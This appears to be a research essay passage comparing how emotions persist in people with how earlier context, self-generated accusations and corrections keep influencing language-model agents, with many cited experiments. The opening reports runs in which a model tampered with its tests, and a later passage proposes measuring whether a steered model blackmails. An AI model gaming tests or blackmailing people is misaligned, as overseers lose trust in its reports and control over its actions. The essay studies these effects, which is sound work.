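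Relief is one of them. A person who has just escaped trouble is often still shaking, and excitation transfer predicts that they will overreact to the next annoyance. In the Qwen experiments by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, task badness fell from a peak of 6.5% of the size of the model's activity to 0.8% by the end of runs in which the model had tampered with the tests. That is close to its level on a solvable task, whereas runs that kept failing honestly ended at 5.6%. The reading followed the model's current view of the task, and a bad hour left little behind once the task looked finished. (In Gemma the runs ended too soon after the cheat to tell.)

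The sources of carry-over should also differ between people and models. Zillmann's men retaliated more after pedalling, which has no hostile meaning, so on the bodily account any arousing experience should increase retaliation. If emotion vectors carry specific concepts and attention retrieves them by relevance, an agent that has just read about a thrilling boat race should be no more hostile towards a colleague who deletes its file, but an agent that has just read about sabotage should be. If the researchers remove the earlier text and its stored keys and values, the influence must disappear completely, because the earlier text has no other way to affect the next token, whereas a cyclist can remain aroused after leaving the gym.

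Explaining the cause should also work differently in models than in people. People discount arousal when they know where it came from, as Cantor's participants did straight after exercise. Researchers could steer a model towards desperation, tell it truthfully that they have done so, and see whether it blackmails less. A person can compare such an explanation with what they feel. A model receives the explanation as more text, which would help only if the model can connect it to the altered activity, or if text about steering happens to make it more cautious. To tell which, the researchers would need to give the same explanation to an unsteered model.

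## How reactions weaken with time in people and with competing text in models

A person's pulse settles soon after a fright, and the emotion usually fades too, though often much later. People count on this when they wait until the next day to answer an angry email. A long time may also pass between an insult and a language-model agent's next decision. The text the agent receives during that time may affect it a great deal, but the passage of time itself does not.

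### How long human emotions last

Early theorists such as Paul Ekman held that an emotion lasts a few seconds. Lange (2023), in *Embedding Research on Emotion Duration in a Network Model*, recounts that studies of real episodes soon found that emotions lasted minutes or even hours. Brans and Verduyn (2014), in *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, asked 408 first-year students in Leuven to recall a recent episode of each of six emotions and say how long it had lasted. An episode ended the first time the student stopped feeling the emotion, other than during sleep, and any return of the feeling counted as a new episode.

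Sadness typically lasted about 18 hours, anger two and a half hours, fear one hour and disgust half an hour (converted from the published logarithms). Individual episodes varied widely, and for anger the range within one standard deviation of the average was 15 minutes to 26 hours. Stronger emotions tended to last longer, but not reliably (the median correlation between intensity and duration was 0.38). The link was weakest for fear, which often ends when the danger does.

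Episodes of all six emotions lasted longer when students thought the event was important and when they ruminated, or went over the event again and again. Reappraisal and distraction at first showed no consistent relation to duration, probably because people try many strategies during a long episode, which makes every strategy appear to go with long episodes. Once Brans and Verduyn controlled for the total amount of regulation, reappraisal was associated with shorter episodes of sadness, anger, guilt and shame, and distraction with shorter episodes of shame and disgust. The students reported all of this from memory, and someone who remembers a long episode may infer that they ruminated, but earlier studies had found the same pattern.

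Lange proposes that an emotion can outlast its cause because its parts set one another off. For example, judging an insult unfair brings hostile feelings and an urge to yell, the heart speeds up, and some of these changes feed back into the feelings. He simulated an outside event that activates all the parts and then fades. The emotion continued after the event if the parts could reactivate one another, and it lasted longer when the links between them were stronger. It stopped as soon as the event did if the parts shared a common cause but did not affect one another. Lange says the evidence tying rumination to this mechanism is indirect.

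Rumination also seems to make events feel more recent. Siedlecka, Capper and Denson (2015), in *Negative Emotional Events that People Ruminate about Feel Closer in Time*, had 288 Americans describe something from the past year that had made them angry, something that had made them feel guilty, or a trip to the supermarket. The more often people had thought about an angering event, the more recent it felt (β = −0.46), after controlling for its actual date and intensity. The relation was weaker for guilt (β = −0.21) and absent for supermarket trips. In a second study with a fuller measure of rumination, the relation for anger was also weaker (β = −0.22). These are correlations, so people may instead think more about events that already feel recent.

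As time passes after a threat, a person's hormones clear, other business takes up their attention, and they reconsider or brood. These processes change the person's reaction more than time itself does, and they continue whether or not the person learns anything new.

### What a pause does to a model

A pause between messages adds no tokens to a model's context, so the output distribution is the same whether the user's next message comes after one second or one week, unless the developer has replaced the model or inserted the date. The server may delete the stored keys and values during a long pause, but recomputing them from the same text gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model between messages as in "temporal isolation", since it can infer the length of the gap only from what arrives next.

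*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with appointments. In one case, an assistant's records contain a health check booked for 6 May, with notes about fasting beforehand. The user comes back and asks how to plan the evening. Only the date on a virtual clock, which the agent could consult, changed between tests; the records and the question stayed the same. One model, qwen3-vl-plus, never consulted the clock after the appointment date and treated the appointment as still to come in 25 of 26 scorable answers.

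The other four models usually checked the clock, but two of them still gave out-of-date advice most of the time. Across several versions of the test, 346 answers came with visible reasoning. In 116 of these, the reasoning included the fact that the date had passed, but the answer contained advice to prepare for it. A longer absence did not reduce the error. When Su and colleagues put the clock reading directly into the record, the error appeared in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. Adding a line with the current date, the appointment date and whether the appointment had passed reduced the errors from 73 to zero in 123 matched pairs.

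A model therefore receives elapsed time only as text, if at all, and may still fail to act on it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, found the same weakness in a different task. They asked people whether an assistant should look something up again after a given gap or rely on its earlier result. Without timestamps, the models agreed with people about as often as random guessing would. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

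Developers can add the missing effect of time. *ChronoState* (2026) feeds elapsed time into a frozen model through a hidden channel, and *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gives agents an artificial mood that settles over several turns. Without such an addition, an agent that writes "The other agent is deleting my work" on Friday evening and resumes the same session on Monday is just as suspicious as when it stopped.

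### A toy calculation of dilution

What can weaken an old sentence is other text. Attention weights sum to one, so each new token takes a share, however small. The following example is invented. It treats one hostile sentence as a single token whose score (the scaled match between query and key) is 8, and it surrounds the sentence with *n* neutral tokens whose score is 0. Because e⁰ = 1, the weight on the hostile sentence is

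e⁸ / (e⁸ + *n*),

where e⁸ is about 2,981.

| Neutral tokens | Score of the hostile sentence | Rival sentences with the same score | Weight on the hostile sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50,000 | 8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 10 | 0.09 |

As the neutral text grows from 2,000 to 50,000 tokens, the sentence loses nine-tenths of its weight, although the sentence itself has not changed. A cue can restore influence lost to competing text. If the agent now finds another file missing, the query at that point matches the old sentence better, so the sentence's score rises to 12 and its weight rises to 0.76, which is more than it had at the start.

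In the rows with rivals, a single rival with a score of 8 takes as much weight as 2,981 neutral tokens. A cue may also raise the rivals' scores along with the target's. If the context contains ten routine messages about the second agent's file changes, and the missing file makes them all as relevant as the hostile sentence, that sentence gets a weight of only 0.09.

Real models have many layers with many attention heads in each, and a sentence that gets little weight in one head may get most of the weight in another. A large weight can still have little effect on the output, because the effect also depends on the value vectors that the weight multiplies. A sentence's influence depends on its position as well as its content.

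### Rivals, position and length in real models

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran a test similar to the toy example on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the code. Liu filled the rest with either neutral material (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with neutral filler stayed at 0.96 to 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements in the same positions, accuracy fell to 0.11 to 0.21.

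Most of the loss in accuracy came from direct contradictions. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 0.97 when no statement gave the river another code, and between 0.25 and 0.52 when at least one did. Liu also measured how much attention the relevant heads gave to the correct statement. Across 126,473 trials, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell, depending on the model, while length explained at most 8%. These measurements predict the failures but don't prove that lost attention causes them, because Liu did not intervene on attention.

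The toy example overstates the effect of neutral text. It predicts heavy dilution by 32,000 tokens, but Liu found almost no loss of performance. A larger gap in scores would explain this, since a sentence with a score of 12 would still hold 0.84 of the weight against 32,000 neutral tokens. The accuracy of Liu's best-studied model also dropped steeply only after the model lost about half of its usual attention to the statement. In a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, however, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

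Larger models show a similar contrast. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a question among neutral text or among other questions. With neutral text at 8,000 tokens, five models did almost as well on a question in the middle as on one at the end, although one of them, a Qwen model, lost about 30 percentage points at greater lengths. With other questions at 32,000 tokens, all five did worse in the middle, by 14 to 90 points. When they got a middle question wrong, their answer matched the correct answer to a surrounding question 76% of the time.

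Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why competing items take so much attention from the relevant one. They assume that each of *N* competing items gets a random score from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of these scores is likely to be higher when there are more items, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. To keep its share of attention, the relevant item's score has to grow roughly as σ√(2 log *N*). *N* counts only items that could plausibly pass for the relevant one, so a long context of irrelevant text may contain very few competitors.

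A token's position also affects how much influence it has. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias to the architecture. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so all later tokens can attend to the first ones, which gain influence with every layer. Residual connections, which carry each position's own vector forward, favour recent tokens, as do position encodings that give nearby text higher scores. In the models studied, the combined effect was often U-shaped, with the beginning and end counting for more than the middle.

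Other tests only partly agree. *MGAL* (2026) found that accuracy was highest near the two ends of the context on word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but that most models did best in the middle when they had to restore a missing sentence. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) examined three models at 32,000 tokens and found that evidence in the final tenth of the context was the most useful, while evidence at the beginning was little more useful than evidence in the middle. Where the U-shape holds, an insult from the first minute of a session could have more effect than one from an hour later, the opposite of fading with age.

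The newest models are far better at finding old text. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on a test that buries eight near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to one of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at lengths between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million, where its predecessor scored 73.8%. So the collapse that Liu saw in small models is not an inevitable result of the architecture. But this is a test of cued recall, because the question specifies exactly what to look for.

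It is harder to measure whether old text affects a decision when nothing refers back to it. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a context of either 200,000 or a million tokens on 42 long tasks. Both groups could keep notes in files, yet the agents with the longer context were 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve. They evidently still benefited, hours later, from text that the other agents had to summarise or drop. Recall scores might not reveal this benefit. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on learning patterns and tracking changes over long inputs, and found clear differences between models with similar recall scores.

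All of these experiments concern facts and tasks, so they don't show whether the effect of a hostile remark on an agent weakens in the same way. The nearest evidence comes from work on users' emotions.

### How long a user's emotion remains detectable

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, asked how long a model's internal activity carries a trace of the emotion in a user's message. They assembled about 400,000 Reddit-style messages in seven categories (six basic emotions and neutral) and trained probes, small classifiers that predict a message's category from the activity of a model whose weights stay fixed. Probes on the raw input embeddings did no better than chance, about 14%. Accuracy peaked at 79.8% three-quarters of the way through the layers of Qwen3-4B, and at 77.6% halfway through those of LLaMA 3.2-3B.

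Zhang and Zhong then let the two models write replies of up to 512 tokens. They used a new probe to identify the emotion in the user's original message from the activity at a single reply token and that token's position. Over the first 400 tokens, the probe's accuracy declined slowest for anger and fear and fastest for joy and surprise. It also declined quickly for disgust, even though the models represented disgust very much like anger.

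The horizontal axis counts tokens rather than time, although the curve looks like emotional decay and Zhang and Zhong speak of a "half-life". If the model had stopped for a week at token 200, the curve would have continued from the same point. The reply probably explains much of the pattern. A model answering an angry user tends to keep soothing and explaining, as Zhang and Zhong point out, whereas it tells a happy user that it is glad and moves on. The activity at token 300 may therefore reflect 300 tokens of soothing more than the original outburst. To separate the effect of the reply from that of the user's message, researchers could follow every message with the same neutral text and see whether anger still outlasted joy.

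The comparison with the Leuven students partly supports this reading. In both studies anger was fairly persistent and disgust was brief, but fear was one of the shorter emotions in the students and one of the most persistent in the models. A student's fear often ended when the danger passed, whereas no danger passes during a single reply, and the reply is still about the user's fear when it ends.

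Models of this size are useful because anyone can inspect their internals. Two of them are enough to show that a trace of early emotion can survive for hundreds of tokens and that some emotions leave a longer-lasting trace than others. They cannot show how long it would survive in a frontier agent's session, which may be a thousand times longer and full of tool results. Every conversation had only one user message, and another Qwen model labelled all the messages and wrote some of them. The probe only reads the trace, so the experiment does not show that the trace changes what the model does. A readable trace of the user's anger is also not the same as a mood of the model's own, and Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a constantly active emotional state and found none.

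### Cues revive human memories too

Old injuries come back to people as well. A song can revive a break-up, and Siedlecka and colleagues note that people with post-traumatic stress disorder may relive an event as though it were happening now. The toy example therefore describes people's response to cues rather well, since an old slight can lie dormant until something brings it to mind, but the comparison leaves out what happens between cues.

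People usually calm down after a slight if nothing reminds them of it, but those who brood keep reminding themselves. A model neither calms down nor broods during a pause, and it can brood only by generating text.

In a person, a cue starts a new episode, as Brans and Verduyn define it, and the body has to become aroused and settle again. In a model, the keys and values stored at the hostile sentence stay the same however much text follows, and the cue changes only how strongly the current position attends to them. A sentence that has had no visible effect for 50,000 tokens can therefore regain its full influence, then lose it again within a few words if the next query matches something else.

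An experiment could separate the two accounts. An agent receives a hostile message from a second agent and later finds a file missing. In between, it has either an idle week, 50,000 tokens of unrelated work, or 50,000 tokens of messages about the second agent's routine edits. If the agent cools down as people do, the idle week should reduce its suspicion. If its reaction weakens because other text competes for attention, the idle week should have no effect, the unrelated work should have little, and the messages about the second agent should have the most. However, a long record of harmless edits is also evidence that the second agent is harmless, which would be enough to make a sensible reader less suspicious. To avoid this, the messages would have to mention the second agent often without hinting at its motives.

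## How an early interpretation feeds later ones, and what a retraction changes

Old text in a context loses influence when other text competes with it, but an agent also keeps producing text that supports it. An agent that has written "The other agent is deleting my work" will probably write more about the other agent, and most of it is likely to agree with that sentence. People also build on first impressions, and often keep them after learning that the evidence was false. The human theory therefore predicts that an agent's early interpretation will shape later ones and that a correction will only partly undo it.

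### From one sentence to a settled view

Suppose the agent has written that the second agent is to blame for its missing configuration file, and that sentence is now in its context. It then reads that the second agent has renamed a folder. Its comment on this will most likely fit the earlier explanation, because models learn from human writing, where an author who has just accused someone seldom drops the accusation a paragraph later. That comment is also added to the context. After a few rounds, the context contains one unexplained event and several sentences that treat it as sabotage. Those sentences repeat a single guess, but the model may respond to them as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

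Self-conditioning is the influence of a model's own earlier output on what it produces next. Unlike a self-fulfilling prophecy, it can harden the agent's view of a second agent even if the second agent does nothing.

A hypothetical example shows what self-conditioning would look like from outside. Suppose an agent comments on five ambiguous events per session and gives a hostile reading 20% of the time. If the readings are independent, all five are hostile in 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of sessions. Now suppose the first reading is still hostile 20% of the time, but each later one has a 60% chance of being hostile if the previous reading was hostile and a 10% chance if it was harmless. The overall share of hostile readings is still 20%, so a developer who checked only the average would see no difference. But all five readings are now hostile in 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%, of sessions, 81 times as many as before.

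### Planted errors in a running sum

A model may make mistakes both early and late in a task simply because the task is hard for it. To detect self-conditioning, researchers have to change the model's earlier output and keep everything else the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

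Some of this is chance. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, its chance of getting *t* steps in a row right is *p*ᵗ, so a model that is 99% reliable has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. They scored each turn on whether the model had added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error did not automatically lower its later scores.

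The team then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, and larger models were affected no less than small ones. Since the turn was the same in every condition, context length cannot explain the difference.

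Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were not affected. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern of its earlier answers. The models' earlier reasoning is also removed from the history, so they think about each turn afresh, and their reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Neither asking models to write out their steps nor telling them to check the previous total was enough on its own.

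This result is encouraging for sums, but it may apply only partly to motives. A reasoning model can recompute a total because the words it needs are still in the context. An agent can reconsider a colleague's motive in the same way only if it goes back to the original log, and the log may not show what the motive was.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. The team reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. In one category, agents correctly noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause because of their own earlier output, which is close to what the suspicious agent does. The team made these judgments by hand about runs that had already failed, so the percentages suggest how common the pattern is but don't prove what caused it.

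### What a trace above 1 means

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured carryover without planting anything. They had three open models answer series of related questions and recorded whether each answer showed a particular behaviour, such as refusing the request, stating something false, or agreeing with the user in a sycophantic way. Write *a* for the probability of the behaviour after an answer that showed it, and *b* for its probability after an answer that did not. The four possible transitions then form a matrix:

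| Previous answer | Next answer shows it | Next answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Showed it | *a* | 1 − *a* |
| Did not | *b* | 1 − *b* |

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal, from top left to bottom right, which here is

*a* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + (*a* − *b*).

If the previous answer makes no difference, *a* equals *b* and the trace is 1. A trace above 1 means the behaviour is more likely after an answer that showed it, and the amount above 1 is the difference in probability. The suspicious agent in the invented example has a trace of 1.5.

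On average, a behaviour was 31 percentage points more likely if the previous answer had shown it (a mean trace of 1.31). Refusal had the highest traces, 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets, and false statements had the lowest, 1.12 and 1.13. On the first refusal dataset, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and about 33% after complying.

Not all of this is self-conditioning. The team had put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent, and a model with no access to its history might also refuse two similar requests for dangerous help. Most of the carryover disappeared when they shuffled the questions, but that would be expected under either explanation. A test on Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because it held the question fixed and compared cases where the previous answer had or had not shown the behaviour. The traces in that test were 1.03 to 1.20, a difference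 of 3 to 20 percentage points, so history seems to matter, but rather less than the headline figure suggests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the false-statement and sycophancy datasets, but those tests did not hold the question fixed.

The open models' internal activity also partly reflected the previous answer. Simhi and colleagues compared the typical activity for answers that showed a behaviour with that for answers that didn't. When a model switched from one kind of answer to the other, its activity turned through only about 77% of the angle between the two activity patterns.

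### Repeated answers and shifting opinions

Models rarely face a history with a hundred planted answers. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a more common situation, in which a model has already given a wrong answer and the user asks again without pointing out the mistake. On multiple-choice tests, the planted answers were random wrong options presented as the model's own. Three small open models performed 10 to 42% worse after one such answer and 24 to 62% worse after five.

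On difficult science questions with four options, seven open models that had seen the same planted mistake ten times chose it in 75 to 99% of their wrong answers. Picking among the wrong options at random would have given about 33%. The models' answers also varied less between attempts, so a user who took consistency as a sign of confidence would have trusted them more.

Larger models did badly too. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, earlier mistakes in the history lowered accuracy by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in spatial reasoning. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45% in coding and 39% in spatial reasoning. For opinions, the history had a larger effect than the user. When asked to take sides on 56 controversial claims, the models departed from their usual side less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user supported the other side, and to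 28% when the other side appeared as the model's own previous answer.

One of the benchmarks asks why characters in short scenarios acted as they did, so it is the closest of these tests to attributing motives. With three earlier wrong answers in the history, Qwen3-4B got 42% of the problems right and Gemma-2-2B almost none. Nam and colleagues then trained the models on a different social-reasoning dataset with wrong answers planted in the history, and their scores rose to 62% and 57%. Training can evidently weaken the loop.

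Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether such shifts extend to actions. They recorded a model's stated position and the action it chose in a related task, such as which tool to use, then tested it again after it had debated, read or done research. In the debates, two models from different families argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a safety question. In the other conditions, a model read long political texts or researched their topics. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position or the action changed.

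| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour | Research: stated belief | Research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

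Shifts after reading and research were smaller than after the debates, but those conditions used different questions, so the topics may partly explain the gap. The debates also mix self-conditioning with persuasion, since the opponent wrote half of the text, and changing one's mind after a good argument is not a fault. Stated beliefs and actions changed separately, which is more worrying for anyone who monitors agents. Claude's actions changed in 40% of the debate cases and its stated beliefs in only 25%. In conversations where one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

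The shifts after reading did not depend on a few decisive passages. When Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each political question, Grok 4 still changed its position after conservative texts in 83 to 90% of cases, compared with 90% for the full texts. DeepSeek's shifts were much smaller and less consistent. If this holds for agents, the general slant of a long log could matter as much as any particular accusation in it.

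The newest frontier models in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer current. A more serious limitation is that the experiments concern errors and opinions, and none tested how an agent behaves after being led to suspect a colleague. The effect could be stronger for suspicions, because a wrong sum conflicts with numbers that are still in the context, whereas an ambiguous event is compatible with the suspicion. It could also be weaker, if training has made models reluctant to accuse anyone.

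### What a correction leaves behind

Suppose the agent now finds a log entry showing that a scheduled clean-up removed its file, and writes that the other agent was not to blame. The accusation, the later comments based on it and the correction are then all in the context.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation with reasoning models. They gave each model a problem and a wrong draft solution, and told it to check the draft step by step, give a verdict and then solve the problem. The drafts came from the strongest open models, so a model was often checking another model's draft. In another version, the team stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. They used only problems that the strongest models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The results below are for graduate-level science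 questions. The last column covers only runs in which the model itself correctly judged the draft wrong, and compares its accuracy in those runs with its accuracy on the same questions without a draft.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled wrong in the prompt | Change after the model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% | −9.1 points |
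| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 32.1% | −19.8 points |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 50.3% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% | −12.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 38.2% | −12.2 points |

Labeling a draft as wrong helps all six models, but on these questions most still do worse than if they had never seen the draft, and none do better. Ruling out one of four options should make a question easier, and on a test of more general knowledge, five of the six models did do better with the labeled draft than with no draft.

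The last column probably understates the problem because it excludes runs where the model missed the error. Even so, recovery varied with the model and the task. The two Nemotron models recovered almost completely or did better than before. On a set of 21 competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B lost 23 points after judging the draft wrong, while the other five models lost almost nothing or gained. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested only on the version without a label, on competition mathematics, and lost at most about six points.

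The draft influences the method as well as the answer. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Cheng and colleagues wrote each solution as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Models that had seen a wrong draft produced solutions closer to it than models that had not, and this was generally true even after the model had judged the draft incorrect. An agent that withdraws an accusation might likewise keep organising its work around the idea that someone is interfering.

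The team also tried training GPT-OSS-20B to start a fresh solution once it had found an error. On one set of competition problems, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% with no draft. On another set it hardly improved. The trained model was also worse at using correct drafts, which would matter for an agent whose first reading is usually right.

A simpler experiment shows the same persistence in plain statements. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then had models continue a sentence confirming the day. In a control version, a dinner was on Thursday instead of the meeting. In eight of nine models, the corrected text made Thursday more likely relative to Monday than the control did, by a factor of about 1.8 to 10. The withdrawn statement still affected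 these models' predictions, though they didn't necessarily answer "Thursday". In the ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corrected text made Thursday relatively less likely than the control did.

### Discredited feedback and a warehouse fire

People also keep early interpretations after the evidence for them is retracted, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked participants to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false feedback on their performance. The experimenters then revealed that they had fixed the feedback in advance. Participants who had received good feedback still rated their ability higher than those who had received bad feedback. In a second experiment, observers who had watched both the feedback and the debriefing also kept their first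 impressions.

The usual explanation is that people have already found reasons for the feedback before they learn it was false. A participant who seems to be failing may recall that she has never been good at reading people, and she still has that memory after the score is retracted. The agent's later comments have much the same effect, because the correction withdraws the original claim but leaves the reasoning based on it.

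The continued influence effect is the related finding that people keep using information they know to be wrong. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still referred to the paint and gas when explaining the fire. They did so less often if the reports also supplied another cause, such as arson. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) likewise concludes from later research that a correction works better when it fills the gap left by the false claim.

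More recent evidence suggests that even a direct denial may achieve little. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated a false statement after reading a chatbot's response to it. When the response explicitly refuted the statement, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. Some participants may have distrusted the chatbot, so this is weaker evidence of continued influence than the warehouse study.

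A replacement also seems to help models more than doubt does. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice. After a turn consisting of "I don't know", the model answered five of them correctly, whereas supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording. The parallel with the warehouse readers is loose, because a model can copy an answer it has just received, while the readers had to work a new cause into their explanation. Still, the result suggests that telling a suspicious agent "a scheduled clean-up removed the file" would help more than telling it "you can't be sure who removed it".

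### Rebuilt memories and exact sentences

People and models therefore both show persistence after correction, as the human theory predicts. But a person recalls an incident by rebuilding it from fragments and general knowledge, so later beliefs can alter the memory. Someone who decided that a colleague was hostile may later remember a sneer that never happened, and after a reconciliation may remember the same meeting as merely awkward. The sentence in an agent's context stays exactly as the agent wrote it, whatever the agent has concluded since.

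A developer can completely remove an accusation's direct effect on a language model by deleting the accusation from the context and running the model again on what remains. No apology or explanation achieves this in a person. People told to disregard something still remember it, and nobody can remove a single belief from a person's memory along with everything that followed from it.

Deleting only the original sentence may not be enough, though. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* also traced how the withdrawn value reached the answer. In six of the nine models, preventing the answer from attending to the withdrawn statement made no difference. The influence disappeared only when none of the later text could attend to the statement either. The later positions, including those of the correction itself, had picked up the old value and passed it on.

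If the developer deletes the sentence and the program recomputes everything after it, the sentence can no longer affect later positions through this internal route, but it can still affect them through what the agent wrote afterward. "The other agent did not delete my work" still contains the accusation, and the comment about the renamed folder still casts suspicion on the second agent. The developer would also have to delete whatever the agent wrote under the influence of its first reading, and even that would not remove a complaint already sent to someone else. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses a design that could measure how much text must be deleted. It branches the conversation at the moment when a model first adopts a false answer, edits the messages kept from before that moment, and compares how the conversation continues.

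Deletion also removes only what the context contributed. When *Not One Belief* put the 81 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B again in a new chat, the model still got every one wrong. Those errors came from its training. An agent whose suspicion came from training would write the same accusation again after it was deleted from the context.

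## What survives the end of a session

Someone whose work is rejected by a colleague will probably keep thinking about it after they go home. They may retell the story that evening, perhaps making the colleague's words sharper, and by morning they may have calmed down or found new reasons to be angry. Even forgetting an event doesn't always end the feeling. In 2010, Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed sad film clips to patients whose brain damage kept them from forming lasting memories, and the patients stayed sad after they had forgotten the clips.

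An agent is more likely to keep a record of a conflict with a colleague than the feeling, because its next session contains only the text that a program loads into it. If that text doesn't mention the colleague, the agent has no grievance, however furious its last message was. If the text includes the sentence "the reviewer is hostile", the agent starts with that conclusion but may have no record of what led to it. Whether an agent holds a grudge therefore depends largely on its files and on what the models writing them leave out.

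### What stays in the context between turns

Within a session, the record is nearly complete. According to Anthropic's developer page *Context windows*, all previous turns remain in the context as a conversation grows, although chat apps may drop the oldest messages first. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as independent, so the model has nothing from the previous exchange unless the developer sends it again or has OpenAI's servers supply it. OpenAI stores single responses for 30 days by default. It also offers stored conversations without that limit, which a developer can resume on another day or device. A resumed conversation still includes any accusation made in it.

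Models used to lose the private reasoning they wrote before answering. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described a conversation in which inputs and outputs carried over from step to step but reasoning did not. OpenAI now has a setting that gives some models their available reasoning from all earlier turns. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and many later models as keeping the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Older Claude models keep only the reasoning from the current turn, though one turn may include many tool calls.

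Suppose an agent speculates in its reasoning that a reviewer is jealous, decides not to mention it, and replies politely. An older model would have lost the speculation by the reviewer's next message, but a current one keeps it in context, where the reviewer can't see it and the developer sees at most a summary. Sinha and colleagues gave the loss of old reasoning between turns as one explanation for why reasoning models resisted their own earlier mistakes, and keeping the reasoning weakens that explanation. Anthropic reports that keeping it does not reduce performance, but task performance doesn't measure how fairly an agent judges people.

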